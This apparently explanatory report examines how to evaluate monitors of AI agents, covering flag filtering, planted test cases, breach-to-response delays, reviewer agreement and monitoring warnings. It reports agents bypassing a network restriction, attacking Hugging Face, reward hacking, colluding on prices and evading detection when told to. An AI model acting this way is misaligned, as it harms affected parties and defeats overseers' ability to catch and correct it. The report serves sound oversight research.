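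According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and the filters narrow these to about 50 that people read. If 1 percent of the flags were correct, that would be 1,000 a week, and people would never see at least 950 of them. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries and human review at the end of this process.

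Planted cases have limits too. If the retailer planted only 20 refunds and the monitor flagged 18, its true sensitivity could be from about 70 to 97 percent. The cases also have to resemble real breaches, which GovAI lists as a condition for trusting the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitor for reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly, reliably detected about 90 percent of known examples. Its sensitivity to undiscovered hacks could be much lower. Pistillo and colleagues add that people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted cases probably overstate the share of real breaches a monitor catches.

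### The time from breach to response

An accurate alarm may come too late to prevent harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts. They illustrate these with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent got around a network restriction to reach an outside chatbot.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From the agent's action to the monitor's flag | Within 15 minutes |
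| From the flag to the start of human review | 3 minutes |
| From the start of review to the end of the run | 2.5 hours |

The monitor and the reviewer were both fast, and about nine-tenths of the delay came after the review. Agents working at the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, one action every 22 seconds, could have taken about 460 actions in that time. A company that published only the time to the first flag would report 15 minutes, which leaves out most of the delay.

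A single average can also hide what happens in an emergency, when many alarms arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take years to clear. That overstates the problem, because Anthropic's monitors produce twenty times as many flags in an ordinary week, and its filters would normally pass only two or three out of 5,000 on to staff. A more serious concern is that the filters might pass on the wrong flags during an incident, and planted cases could help test for this.

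### Checking the reviewers

Human judgements usually serve as the standard for a monitor, so an operator should check how consistent they are. The simplest method is to give two reviewers the same cases, but raw agreement is misleading when breaches are rare. If each reviewer marks 5 percent of cases as breaches at random, they will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

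κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two random reviewers have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. When three people labelled 60 messages from the committee task, each pair's kappa was between 0.70 and 0.94. They only had to decide which option a message supported. Judging whether a reply misled a customer is harder, so reviewers would probably agree less.

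Reviewers can also agree because they both read the monitor's explanation first and accepted it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent secretly favoured. An operator can guard against this influence by having reviewers judge some cases before they see the monitor's conclusion, and by mixing in cases that the monitor did not flag.

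### Comparing the monitor with other sources

The operator can also check whether the monitor flagged incidents that came to light in other ways. The retailer might learn of them through customer complaints, a bank's fraud report or a mismatch in the accounts. A miss reveals a gap in the monitoring, as when Hugging Face discovered an attack by OpenAI's agents that none of OpenAI's monitoring had flagged.

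A match between a monitor's flags and employees' reports is limited evidence that the monitor works. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months and said that it had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others that they had not reported. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there are 100 breaches, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. If the monitor flags all 20 obvious breaches and eight subtle ones, it has flagged everything that employees reported but only 28 of the 100 breaches, a sensitivity of 28 percent.

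OpenAI's other figures are more informative about false alarms than about missed breaches. The monitor examined tens of millions of coding sessions, and about 1,000 triggered an alert of moderate severity. Even if all of these alerts were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be at most about 0.01 percent. No real session triggered an alert of the highest severity. There may have been no serious misbehaviour, or the monitor may have missed it, and only planted cases of comparable severity could help distinguish the two.

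### Telling agents that someone is watching

The evidence is mixed on whether agents behave better when they know about a monitor. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes a simulated market in which two sellers used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 to set prices for 300 rounds, with 20 runs per prompt. A profit gain of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means monopoly profits.

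| What the prompt told the agents | Average price | Profit gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about monitoring | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| Someone will monitor your behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Someone will monitor your thoughts | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Someone will monitor both | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |

Prices stayed above the competitive level of $1.47 under every prompt. The profit gain fell by more than a third when the prompt mentioned monitoring of behaviour, but that difference of 0.16 is within the margin of error for 20 repetitions. The evidence is stronger that prices fell when the prompt mentioned both kinds of monitoring, although this result would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons in the table. A warning about monitoring of thoughts alone had no visible effect. In one variant, agents whose prompt hinted at cooperation colluded significantly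 more after that warning, and their written reasoning looked no more suspicious.

These agents received only a sentence in a prompt and faced no penalty for colluding. But even when the researchers added a "warden", a model that imposed fines, the profit gain fell only to 0.39. The results may not apply to larger models. GPT-5.4 responded better than the small model to instructions not to collude, but those instructions were a different kind of prompt.

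Warning agents about a monitor can also make it less sensitive. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the committee's agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 71 percent. When they also told the colluders to avoid detection, it fell to 55 percent. Most of the loss came from a general drop in scores, including those of innocent agents, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. Nobody had trained these agents to defeat the monitor, and such training might have had a larger effect.

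Fewer alarms after an announcement could therefore mean fewer breaches or a weaker monitor. The operator should repeat the planted tests and recalibrate the threshold before concluding that the warning worked. It can also compare the alarms with a record that doesn't depend on what the agents write. If the retailer's payment service lists as many unapproved refunds above $50 as before, the warning has reduced the alarms but not the breaches.
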